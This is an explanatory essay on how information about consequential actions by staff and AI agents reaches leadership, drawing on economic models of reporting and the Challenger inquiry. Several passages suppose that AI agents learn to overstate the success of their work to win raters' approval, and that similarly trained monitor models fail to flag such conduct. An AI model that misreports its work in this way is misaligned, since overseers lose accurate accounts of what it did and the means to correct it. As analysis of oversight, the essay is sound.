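# How organisations keep leadership informed of consequential actions by AI agents and staff

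## What it takes for leadership to be informed

Informing leadership means telling the people with final authority over an organisation what it has done. These people may be a chief executive, senior officers, a board or, in government, a minister. They do little of the organisation's work themselves. They give authority to delegates and rely on others to tell them when a delegate has done something that matters. A delegate can be a member of staff or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes such a system as a loop in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the outcome and plans again.

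Leadership does not need to hear about most of what delegates do. An action is consequential if it costs enough, is hard enough to reverse, or affects outsiders enough that leadership would want to know about it. Leaders seldom write down in full what they would want to know, and this causes considerable trouble.

The reporting line is the route news should take from a delegate to leadership, often through several managers. Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority. An escalation threshold is a rule, set in advance, for which events staff or software must escalate, to whom and how fast. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor describes an early example in *Shop Management* (1903), his manual for running a factory, where a "balance clerk" keeps a running count of materials and notifies the purchasing agent at once when stock falls below a set figure.

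Notification means telling a superior about an action, while approval means getting the superior's consent before taking it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a review of AI agents that shop for people, lists both among the safeguards companies use, with alerts for notification and confirmation prompts for approval. Approval gives the superior more control, but work stops until somebody answers. It is an open question which actions by AI agents should require approval and which only notification. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks whether the agent must report on its activities or seek consent along the way, in which circumstances and how often.

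### Five steps from action to knowledge

A hypothetical company makes kitchen equipment and buys its cardboard packaging month by month. A purchasing clerk may sign orders of up to $50,000. Any commitment above $250,000 must go to the finance director within one working day. One Monday the clerk signs an unusual contract to pay $20,000 a month for three years, with no way out after the first 14 days. The price per box is good, and the total commitment is $720,000.

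When a clerk signs a contract without permission, the company is probably still bound by it if the supplier has dealt with that clerk for years at the company's invitation. Under the rule of apparent authority, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a delegate (the "agent") can commit the person who grants the authority (the "principal") if the other side reasonably believes that the delegate has authority and that belief goes back to something the principal said or did. A court may also treat the company as knowing whatever the clerk knew, even if nobody at the top knew it. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose buyer learns of a third party's claim on a property and doesn't tell her. The collector takes the property subject to that claim, just as if she had known.

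For the finance director to know it in fact, and soon enough, five things have to happen:

1. Recording: a person or a system stores a trace of the action.
2. Noticing: somebody, or some program, looks at that trace.
3. Recognition: whoever looks sees that the action is consequential.
4. Sending: the news goes to the right person, one with the authority to respond.
5. Understanding in time: that person grasps what happened while there is still something to do about it.

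Any one of these can fail in a company whose arrangements for the other four are sound.

Suppose the clerk agreed to the three-year term over the phone, and the purchasing system shows only a $20,000 order. A careful reviewer who reads every order that week, knows the rules and can call the finance director would still miss the term, because it isn't in the record.

Or suppose the full contract is in the system, but the company signs 400 contracts a month and the reviewer opens 20 of them, so the chance that anyone reads this one is one in twenty. A monitor (a person, program or AI model that watches a delegate's actions and flags some of them) would improve the odds, as long as its precision, the share of its alerts that are about something real, is tolerable. A reviewer who receives mostly false alarms soon goes back to sampling. The company could also search stored records for events that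 nobody noticed when they happened. This retrospective review might well find the contract, but only some months after the 14 days have run out.

A reviewer can miss a problem even when the document contains everything needed to spot it. Here, the reviewer compares $20,000 with the clerk's limit of $50,000, sees no breach and closes the file without multiplying by 36 to get the total of $720,000.

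In another version, the reviewer does the multiplication and writes to the head of purchasing, who is the clerk's manager. The manager has a savings target to meet, likes the price, and decides to wait until the next quarterly meeting to mention the matter. The finance director would have cancelled the contract that afternoon.

Finally, the news may reach the finance director on Tuesday, as one line in a thirty-page weekly summary: "packaging supply terms extended". She takes it for a routine renewal. Two months later, when she tries to change supplier, she learns what the extension committed the company to.

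These failures all look the same to the finance director, because none gives her a reason to worry, but their remedies have little in common. A company that responds to every such surprise by storing more data fixes only the recording step.

If an AI agent does the clerk's job, the law does not require a human to have reviewed its work for a contract to form. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, software acting for two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The same rule is in a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which concludes that AI agents can probably bind the people they act for. An exception applies where the system gave a person no chance to prevent or correct an error, but it protects individuals, and a company could not count on it.

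Recording improves because the agent's log holds every message and clause, but the other steps get harder. Overnight, the agent signs contracts on similar terms with forty suppliers of parts and packaging. Each contract is within the $50,000 monthly limit, but together they commit the company to $28.8 million. The agent has followed its instructions to lower unit prices and respect the limit. Nobody told it that the length of a contract matters, or whom to write to if a contract looked odd. The 14 days begin for all forty contracts at once.

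### The exception principle

No finance director can read 400 contracts a month. The usual solution is the exception principle, which Taylor described more than a century ago. He thought it sad to see the head of a big firm "fairly swamped" by paper, initialling every letter and report in the belief that this kept him in touch. Under this principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare each result with earlier ones. An assistant reads these first and points out the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages or set standards. The manager can then get an overall view in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy and on judging the people under him. Most alerts, dashboards and escalation thresholds work this way.

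Taylor's exception principle saves the manager's time by having somebody else decide what counts as an exception, usually somebody with less authority and a weaker idea of what leadership cares about. Taylor told that person to compare results with averages and standards, which works in a factory where the same costs and quantities recur every month. It works badly for the packaging contract, because a three-year commitment with no exit has no past average. The price per box does have one, so an assistant following Taylor's instructions would judge the contract by that price and report it to the manager as good news.

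A manager who no longer sees the underlying reports also cannot tell whether an empty list of exceptions means that nothing unusual happened or that the assistant missed something. Taylor took precautions against missing and careless reports. One member of the planning office worked from a timetable of every report due and kept "bothering the man who is behind hand" until his report came in. Workmen wrote their returns on the same card as their hours, and the office did not enter their pay until the returns were correct. These precautions get reports written and delivered, but they do not test the judgement of whoever sorts them.

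Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to AI agents. They argue that a person cannot review each of an agent's actions without losing the benefit of delegating, and should instead set conditions beforehand under which the agent must stop and hand over: high uncertainty, a new kind of situation, high stakes, or signs that its conduct is drifting over time. Their example of drift is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a decent reason, such as a full slot or a minor topic, so none is an exception on its own. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, because students tend to ask at short notice, and she would never have agreed to that. Baum and colleagues propose that she regularly inspect what the agent did and revise its conditions accordingly,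 which means that someone still has to look at ordinary cases. Their argument is philosophical and leaves open whether busy people would keep up such inspections.

### How AI agents differ from staff as delegates

Writers on AI agents commonly claim that agents differ from staff in five ways. Most of these claims come from reasoning about how the systems work, and measurements may or may not support them.

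Speed is the most obvious problem. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that oversight designed for escalation at human pace becomes overloaded. If they are right, the last of the five steps suffers most, because an accurate message sent to the right person may still arrive too late.

They also note that a company can run many copies of one agent, so a flaw in the design is present in every copy, whereas forty clerks would probably not all misread a rule in the same way. The danger is still partly in the future. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry representatives for a snapshot of mid-2026, report that few organisations yet link agents together on purpose, and that agents that deal with customers mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits.

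An AI agent's actions should be easier to log completely than a clerk's, because the agent acts through software that can store everything it does, while much of a clerk's working day leaves no record. But a company has to choose to keep such logs and design them well. Reid and colleagues note that when several agents share a task, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. A log of actions also does not show why the agent took them, and Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents whose decisions people cannot interpret. Even when a log is complete, its length may make it harder for people to notice the consequential actions.

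Staff have careers to protect, which gives them reasons to keep quiet. DeMott observes that delegates ordinarily have a legal duty to disclose material facts, yet may hold back when they believe that the principal would rather not know. Under the American Law Institute's text, a delegate who seeks consent to a conflict of interest must disclose the material facts unless the principal has shown that it does not wish to know them. An AI agent has no salary or promotion at stake, so it might be the more candid delegate. But Baum and colleagues point out that an agent without interests of its own can still have acquired dispositions that diverge from what its principal wants. A disposition to present work as successful would be one example. The lack of a career also removes a way to enforce accurate reporting. Taylor could withhold a workman's pay until the report was right, but Reid and colleagues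 note that the threat of dismissal means nothing to an AI agent.

The last claim is that AI agents cannot reliably tell what a superior would want to know. Baum and colleagues argue that new employees learn an organisation's priorities from training, colleagues and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An AI agent, they argue, does not learn this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next time, so the principal has to spell out the priorities beforehand. This may overstate the gap. A language model is trained on a vast amount of writing about business and may well recognise that finance directors dislike contracts without an exit. It is more likely to lack information about the particular company and director. If so, agents should fail to recognise plainly dangerous actions less often than actions that are consequential only in their local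 setting.

### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence are relevant to these claims. Inquiries and incident records come closest to tracing a single action through all five steps, but both start from events that came to light, so they are most likely to miss actions that leaders never heard of.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Which conditions are enough to make information disappear on its way up | The results depend on the assumptions, and a model cannot say how often the conditions hold |
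| Inquiries into organisations | Who knew what, and when, from documents and testimony | They follow disasters, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were |
| Experiments and surveys on staff | Why people withhold bad news, and how many say they do | Stakes in experiments are low; surveys rely on people's own accounts |
| Trials of escalation rules | Whether a fixed threshold changes what people pass up, and what follows | They suit dangers that show in measurable signs, which many office decisions lack |
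| Experiments on AI agents | Whether agents disclose their actions under controlled conditions | The tasks are artificial, and newer models soon replace the ones tested |
| Records of deployed agents | What monitors flag in real work, and how often | The companies that run the agents usually choose what to publish |
| AI incidents of 2026 | How long leaders took to learn of real events | The cases are few, and many details come from the companies involved |
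| Laws and company policies | What organisations must report, or promise to | A duty on paper does not show that anyone carried it out |

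## Models of why information is lost between delegates and leaders

The finance director of the packaging company could miss the three-year contract even if everyone below her were honest and wanted her to know about it. She could also miss it because someone would rather she didn't look closely. Economists and organisation theorists have modelled both cases. In each model, they state assumptions about a small imaginary organisation and work out what people will report and what leadership will know.

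### Losses that nobody intends

March and Simon (1993) describe "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Suppose a reviewer hurries through forty pages of a supplier's terms, finds one clause odd, decides that it probably doesn't matter and writes "terms acceptable". The head of purchasing doesn't learn that the reviewer had any doubt. He can disbelieve the summary, but he can rarely check it without reading the forty pages himself, so he usually relies on it. Whoever writes such summaries gains a good deal of influence over what the organisation does.

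This argument depends only on people having limited time and a summary being shorter than its source. Uncertainty absorption is therefore hard to avoid, since an organisation without it would have to send every document to the top. March and Simon do not estimate how much information is lost.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a model in which losses multiply from one level to the next. He started from the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that people at the top of large, authoritarian organisations tend to base decisions on a false picture of the world. In the model, every superior has the same number of subordinates, only the lowest level makes anything, and pay rises by a fixed ratio from level to level. Each subordinate fulfils a fixed fraction of what the superior intends, and no one makes up for losses at another level. Williamson called the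 accumulated shortfall control loss.

Losses compound as information moves up through an organisation. If each layer passes on 90% of the important information it receives, only 59% (0.9^5) remains after five layers. For 90% to reach the top, each layer would have to pass on about 98%. Managers who pass on 90% probably think they report conscientiously, and their superiors might well agree.

Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. In his model, as a firm adds layers, the wage bill per productive worker levels off at a nearly constant figure, while useful output per worker keeps shrinking. At some point another layer costs more than it brings in. Without control loss, there would be no such limit. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and the true fraction, which can't be derived from the model, surely differs between a warehouse fire and a packaging contract.

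The limit on firm size also depends on the method of supervision. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that the limit disappears if employees cannot tell when a superior is monitoring them, but may remain if they can. Surprise checks can therefore influence employees' work even when no one is checking.

Another remedy is to add a second route for information to reach leaders. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulations of organisations with 3 to 11 levels to study dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between each superior and subordinate. As a rough illustration, if two reporting lines each have a 59% chance of delivering a piece of news, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one delivers it is 83%. If both lines rely on the same two-word summary from the same reviewer, the second adds very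 little.

### A delegate who wants a slightly different decision

Information can be lost even when a delegate reports directly to a leader. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a delegate who knows something the leader doesn't and sends the leader one message. The delegate can send any message without direct penalty, and the leader cannot check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The two want nearly the same decision, and the model shows how much worse off a small difference makes them. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the formula for the simplest version of the model, which suits a worked example.

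The packaging company is replacing its warehouse software, and a project manager reports to the finance director on its progress. The true state of the project, s, is a number between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. The director chooses what share of the requested budget to release, a, also between 0 and 1. She wants this share to equal s, so her loss is (a − s)². The manager believes in the project a little more than she does and always wants the share to be 0.05 higher, so his loss is (a − s − 0.05)².

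Suppose the delegate reports precise numbers and the leader believes them. When the true state is 0.50, he reports 0.55, which gets him the budget he wants. She knows his preferences, so she starts to subtract 0.05. He expects the subtraction and adds more. Exact reporting can't last, because whatever she subtracts, he gains by exaggerating slightly more.

Coarse reports remain credible because, with only a few phrases available, the manager cannot exaggerate slightly. He has to move up to the next phrase, which may produce a larger budget than even he wants. At the boundary between two phrases, he must be indifferent between them. Under Wolitzky's formula, which expresses this condition, each boundary equals twice the one before, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias. Each range of states is therefore wider than the range below it by four times the bias, here 0.2.

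If the lowest range has width w, three ranges have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so 3w + 0.6 = 1 and w is 0.133. Four ranges would need 4w + 1.2 = 1, which would make w negative, so there can be at most three distinct reports. With three, the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. The manager says "serious trouble" below 0.133, "some problems" from there to 0.467, and "all is well" above that. The director responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733 of the budget.

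He sticks to this because the accurate phrase gets him closer to the budget he wants. If the state is 0.40, for example, he wants a budget of 0.45. The accurate phrase, "some problems", gets him 0.300, which is 0.15 too little, while "all is well" would get him 0.733, which is 0.283 too much.

In this model, managers send the same "all is well" report in 53% of states, for projects that deserve anything from less than half of their budget to all of it. Bad news is reported more precisely than good news, because a manager who wants more money has no reason to claim falsely that his project is failing. The director therefore hears about disasters, contrary to the common complaint that bad news doesn't reach leaders, but she can't tell a mediocre project from an excellent one.

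The same formula gives the results for other sizes of bias:

| Manager's bias | Most distinct reports possible | Share of states reported as "all is well" | Director's average squared error, using the reports | The same, if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.063 |

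The last column shows that a leader may do better to delegate a decision than to ask for reports and decide herself. With a bias of 0.05, the director's error is about six times as large when she decides on the manager's reports as when she lets him set the budget. The manager would also prefer to decide, since he too is worse off when the director cannot believe him in detail. Wolitzky notes that delegation can achieve outcomes that cheap talk cannot, because it binds the leader to a decision rule in advance. This is not a reason to stop asking for reports, because the result holds for a small, known bias and a decision the manager is competent to make. A $720,000 commitment by a clerk who hasn't multiplied by 36 meets neither condition.

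The three-report outcome is also the best case. In another possible outcome, which economists call babbling, the director ignores whatever the manager says, so the manager has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative outcome, and Wolitzky describes later work that gives this some formal support. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof of the central theorem and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

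The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. If two people both know the state, the director can ask them separately and threaten to make a decision they both dislike if their answers differ. Wolitzky shows that full honesty is then possible, but warns that a decision bad enough for everybody may not be realistic. This result is the best theoretical argument for asking a second person who was there.

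Evidence that the leader can check makes a bigger difference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, if a leader knows that her manager has a test result and he doesn't show it to her, she assumes the worst. He therefore does better to show any result except the very worst, so almost all results are disclosed. This reasoning fails if she doesn't know that a test took place, which is usually the case when nobody has told a leader about something. The paper itself models the intermediate case, where people can lie but lying has a cost for them. Reports are then more informative than under cheap talk, but they tend to be inflated, and the leader still can't tell the best states apart because they all lead to the same glowing report.

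These models all assume that the delegate already knows the facts. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the delegate instead chooses what to find out before reporting, and learning more takes more effort. She reports everything she knows, but she learns less because there is little point in working to uncover details that the leader would not believe. An investigator who later searched her files for a suppressed warning would find none, because she never looked into the matter.

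### A supervisor who covers for a subordinate

Leaders often deal with biased delegates by appointing somebody to check them. Tirole studied what happens when the checker and the delegate can offer each other more than the leader can offer either. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper he published in revised form in 1986, models an organisation with three levels: a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent who does the work. In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number, which he can understate.

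If the principal can see every payment between the three, she can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a flat salary, whatever he reports. He then has no reason to lie, and she can reward the worker according to the count as if she had done the counting herself.

Now suppose that the worker can do the engineer favours the principal cannot see. The worker loses money if the engineer reports a high count, and the engineer loses nothing by reporting a low one, so the worker will share part of what he saves in return for a low count. Tirole shows that in this example the principal, who could previously learn everything by paying the engineer a salary, now learns nothing however much she pays, and might as well not hire the engineer. The result is this extreme because she has no information of her own. If she later observes something related to quality, such as customer complaints,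 she can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the information.

Tirole expects that most of the favours won't be money. A foreman, for example, depends on his workers to keep the shop running smoothly and to cover awkward shifts. In the packaging company, the clerk's contract helps the head of purchasing meet his savings target, so the two need never discuss hiding it.

Tirole concludes that long relationships help such alliances form, which is a reason to use outside consultants or move officials between posts. He also concludes that strong incentives for the worker make concealment more valuable, so an organisation that cannot see the favours has to keep its bonuses modest. It will also tend to rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion. As direct evidence he cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state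 tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and superiors had great trouble learning about the shops from them. His observations fit the model, but they come from two public bodies where managers had unusually little power over careers.

The cost of collusion depends a good deal on whether the engineer can forge his evidence. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, analyses a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort and concludes that collusion adds no cost for the principal if the report is "hard" information, which the supervisor may be able to hide but cannot invent. The engineer's opinion of the faulty pieces would not qualify, but a photograph of them with a serial number on each would come close.

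### Passing up only the hard problems

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) models an organisation in which everyone wants the same thing, so bias and favours play no part. Knowledge is expensive to acquire, and so is the time of those who have it. It is therefore efficient to teach production workers to solve common problems and have them pass the rest to specialists, who can solve rarer ones and may pass the rarest further up. The organisation forms a pyramid because fewer problems reach each higher level. Taylor's exception principle is the efficient arrangement in this model, and most of what leaders don't hear is information they should not spend time on.

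Suppose the company signs 400 contracts a month, the clerks can settle 90% of them, and the head of purchasing can settle 90% of the rest. He sees 40 contracts and the finance director sees 4. At half an hour per contract, he spends 20 hours a month on them and she spends 2. If all 400 went to her, she would need 200 hours.

The arithmetic works only if people know which problems they cannot solve. Garicano's model assumes that they do and that they ask for help, so the only difficulty is finding someone who has the answer. The clerk with the three-year contract never asked anybody, because her rare problem looked like a common one. The model explains well why leaders should hear little, but it is a poor guide to whether they hear the right things.

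*Organization Design* (1974), which builds on Herbert Simon's theory of cognitive limits, explains an organisation's form by how uncertain its work is. When surprises become too frequent, leaders cannot handle them all. The organisation can then give units spare time and stock so that fewer surprises matter, make each unit self-contained, invest in information systems, or let people settle matters directly with colleagues in other departments. The first two options reduce the amount of information that has to travel, and a company that only buys better reporting software overlooks them.

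Any of these models can explain why the packaging contract never reaches the finance director, but their remedies sometimes conflict. For example, giving the clerk more discretion is sensible if her bias is small but dangerous if her supervisor is covering for her. Finding out which model fits a given company requires evidence from documents, testimony or experiments.

### The case against telling leaders everything

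Some models imply that leadership can know too much. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A director who has the right to decide but knows nothing about the options will approve whatever a knowledgeable buyer proposes, as long as their interests are close enough, which gives the buyer real authority. If the director learns more, she overrules the buyer more often, and he has less reason to look for good options.

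A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Let E be the chance that the director learns enough to pick the best supplier herself, which is worth 1 to her. Otherwise, she approves the buyer's proposal if he has found a good one, which is worth 0.8 to her because his taste differs slightly. If neither of them finds anything, she gets 0. The buyer chooses an effort e, which is also his chance of finding a good proposal. He loses e²/2 from the effort and gains 1 if she approves his proposal. Since his effort matters only when she is uninformed, he chooses e = 1 − E. Her expected gain is therefore E + 0.8(1 − E)².

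If the director never learns anything, she gets 0.80. If she learns enough half the time, she gets 0.70, even if the information is free. She does better than if she knew nothing only when she is informed more than three quarters of the time. A moderately well informed director does worst because what she knows discourages the buyer but isn't enough to let her replace him.

The argument is sound, but it concerns information that arrives while the leader can still overrule the buyer, so it is mainly an argument against requiring her approval. A notification that arrives after the contract is final should discourage him much less, though he may still worry about what she will think of him. The effect also depends on how many decisions she has a say in. If escalation thresholds give her a say in one contract in a hundred, the buyer's effort in the example above falls by only 1%. Aghion and Tirole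 discuss ways a superior can make her restraint believable, such as taking on so many subordinates that she has no time to interfere.

A simpler and probably stronger objection is that leaders have limited attention. If every contract goes to the finance director and she has time for only a few, she is no more likely to read the dangerous one than the reviewer was. The company has made its busiest person responsible for noticing the problem, and has given everyone below her an excuse, since they can say that they told her. The usual reply is to send her less and choose it better, which requires a rule that weighs the burden of false alarms against the harm of a missed event.

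The third objection, which leaders seldom make in public, is that knowledge creates obligations. A director who learns that a supplier is probably breaking the law must either act, which will hurt her in some way, or explain later why she didn't. If she can truthfully say that nobody told her, she may avoid both. She will prefer not to ask whenever acting on the answer would hurt her more than she expects to suffer for not asking. Her staff can work this out without being told, because they see what happens to colleagues who bring her such news.

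Deniability of this kind protects the director far better than it protects the company, because a court may treat the company as knowing what its clerk knew. Legal duties that penalise not knowing can also change whether staying uninformed benefits her. But leaders can have respectable reasons to stay uninformed. Governments keep ministers out of individual prosecutions, and banks keep their traders from learning about mergers their colleagues are advising on. In such cases, unlike that of a director who simply hopes nobody tells her, the organisation specifies in advance what the leader must not hear and names somebody else who must hear it.

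### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Kolt uses the economic theory of delegation to sort the problems of AI agents into three groups: the agent knows things its principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Most of the models above assume a delegate who wants money, promotion or an easy life. Taking those motives away removes only some of the causes of lost information.

Uncertainty absorption hardly depends on motive, so it applies fully to AI agents. An agent that has read two hundred documents and sent fifty emails reports to its principal in a paragraph. If it hands parts of the task to other agents, each returns a summary, and the final report is a summary of summaries. But the log can preserve the evidence, so a manager who doubts the report can check it, though they may not have time. March and Simon's manager could rarely check at all.

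Williamson's calculation multiplies the share of information that each layer passes on, so if five layers each pass on 90%, about 59% reaches the top. This assumes that each layer loses different information. If the layers are five copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, whatever gets past the first copy probably gets past the rest, and about 90% would arrive. But the missing 10% would be the same kind of item every time, and a second reporting line made up of more copies would miss it too. Human staff lose more information, but their losses are more scattered, so someone in the organisation has usually heard about what leaders missed.

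In models like Crawford and Sobel's, the bias usually comes from career motives, but training can also produce one. If the people who rate an agent's reports during training prefer to read that a task went well, the agent may learn to write that it did. The damage depends on whether the agent adapts its exaggeration to the reader. If an agent always overstates progress by 0.05, a director who has measured this can subtract 0.05 and know the state exactly. Subtraction failed with the project manager only because he expected it and exaggerated more. A fixed bias should therefore do much less damage than a strategic one of the same size. However, a company could make a fixed bias strategic by continuing to train the agent on whether its reports won approval.

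Software can also enforce disclosure commitments that people find hard to keep. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from models in which the sender commits to a disclosure policy before learning the facts, which makes possible outcomes that cheap talk cannot reach. A clerk who promises to report every contract above $250,000 may later decide not to. If a program outside the agent computes the total value of each contract and sends it to the finance director, the agent cannot withhold the facts the program was set up to report.

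An AI agent and an AI monitor seem unlikely to trade favours of the kind Tirole describes, since neither works shifts that the other could cover. If they had similar training, however, faults could still go unreported, because the monitor may fail to flag conduct that it would have produced itself. A more familiar danger is that the manager who supervises the agent also bought it and promised savings from it. He is in much the same position as Tirole's engineer, because every fault he reports counts against his own decision.

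Garicano's assumption that workers know the limits of their knowledge is the most doubtful one for AI agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goals people give to AI systems with contracts that cannot cover every case. Employees fill the gaps with shared norms and a sense of what others would accept, and the paper argues that an AI system needs some substitute for these. The agent that signed forty contracts within its monthly limit had such a gap in its instructions and didn't treat it as a reason to ask. Asking would have taken the agent almost no effort, but answering would have taken the finance director's time. An agent that ignored this could equally well ask about everything.

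The argument that overruling delegates discourages initiative is much weaker for AI agents. An agent has no obvious reason to search less carefully for suppliers because a director overruled it last week, unless its developers train it on the outcome. Leadership can therefore intervene in an agent's work more often than in a human buyer's without discouraging it. The main drawbacks are delay and the attention it takes from the people who intervene.

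## Inquiries into organisations whose leaders were not told

Investigators can find out which of these models fits an organisation only by collecting its documents and questioning its people. Official inquiries have done this for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, the collapse of Barings bank and the sales scandal at Wells Fargo. In all three, people inside the organisation knew of the danger, or held the figures that would have revealed it, well before its leaders understood it.

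### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reported later that year. It traced the accident to a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

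NASA numbered its levels of management. Marshall's project managers were at Level III, below Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme (Level II), and Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters (Level I). Aldrich and Moore were responsible for the launch.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who learned or decided what |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 2:00 pm | Moore, Aldrich and the rest of the launch team hear that the temperature will drop to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) overnight. All members are asked to review the situation and call if problems arise. |
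| 2:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers in Utah discuss the forecast and fear that cold O-rings will seal too slowly. |
| 5:45 pm | Thiokol tells Marshall. Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, hears a recommendation to delay and urges his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz hears only questions that need looking into. |
| 7:00 pm | Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, tell Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol has raised a concern. |
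| 8:45 pm | Thiokol recommends against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Mulloy disputes the reasoning, and another Marshall manager says he is appalled. |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol's staff confer among themselves. Two engineers keep objecting until they see that nobody is listening, and four managers make the decision. |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol recommends launching. Reinartz asks whether anyone disagrees, and nobody speaks. |
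| 11:30 pm | Mulloy and Reinartz telephone Aldrich about rough seas where ships are due to recover the boosters. They do not mention the O-rings. |
| 28 January, 5:00 am | Mulloy and Reinartz tell Lucas that Thiokol's concern has been resolved, and he sees its signed recommendation to launch. |
| 9:00 am | The launch team discusses ice on the launch pad. Apparently nobody brings up the O-rings. |

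Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The engineers had recognised the danger within hours of seeing the forecast and had put it on charts, so the first three of the five steps worked. The fourth step, sending, failed at Level III, where Reinartz, by his own account, decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

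The 11:30 call shows how he and Mulloy could think this was proper. NASA had a list of launch commit criteria, the conditions a launch had to meet, and people used it to decide what to report to higher levels. Mulloy called Aldrich about the weather in the recovery area because it was on the list, though only as an advisory criterion. The temperature of the joints, the condition that mattered, was not on the list, and Mulloy told the Commission that he still considered it a Level III issue that his level had settled. The next morning, a team inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature.

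Lucas heard about the matter twice, each time in a short account. The second account included the conclusion that Thiokol had been worried and was now satisfied. This is what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Lucas did not pass this on to Moore or Aldrich, because he saw no issue left to report and because it was Reinartz who reported to Aldrich. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

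Aldrich and Moore also did not know the O-rings' history. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after inspectors found damage to a second, reserve O-ring, Mulloy's project placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich could have learned of the damage in other ways, but a task force on the joints did not report to his level, and money for redesigned casings went directly between headquarters and Marshall. NASA also required projects to log every flight anomaly and send him the log, but the booster project did not log O-ring erosion because it did not count it as an anomaly.

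### Did Marshall's managers hide the problem?

The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the charge was that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, yet failed to inform senior officials or act promptly.

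The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. She argues that the managers largely followed NASA's rules and did not set out to hide anything. Early flights came back with O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers studied it, found what they believed was a margin of safety, and accepted it. When the next flight returned safely with similar damage, that damage became the standard for judging later flights. Somewhat worse damage then looked like a small change from the usual amount, although it was far from the original design, so nobody had to decide to fly with a dangerous joint. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

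Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of labour, procedures and reporting rules keep people from knowing things, even if nobody intends it. Each level sees a shorter version of what the level below saw, and specialists in one office seldom read what another office writes.

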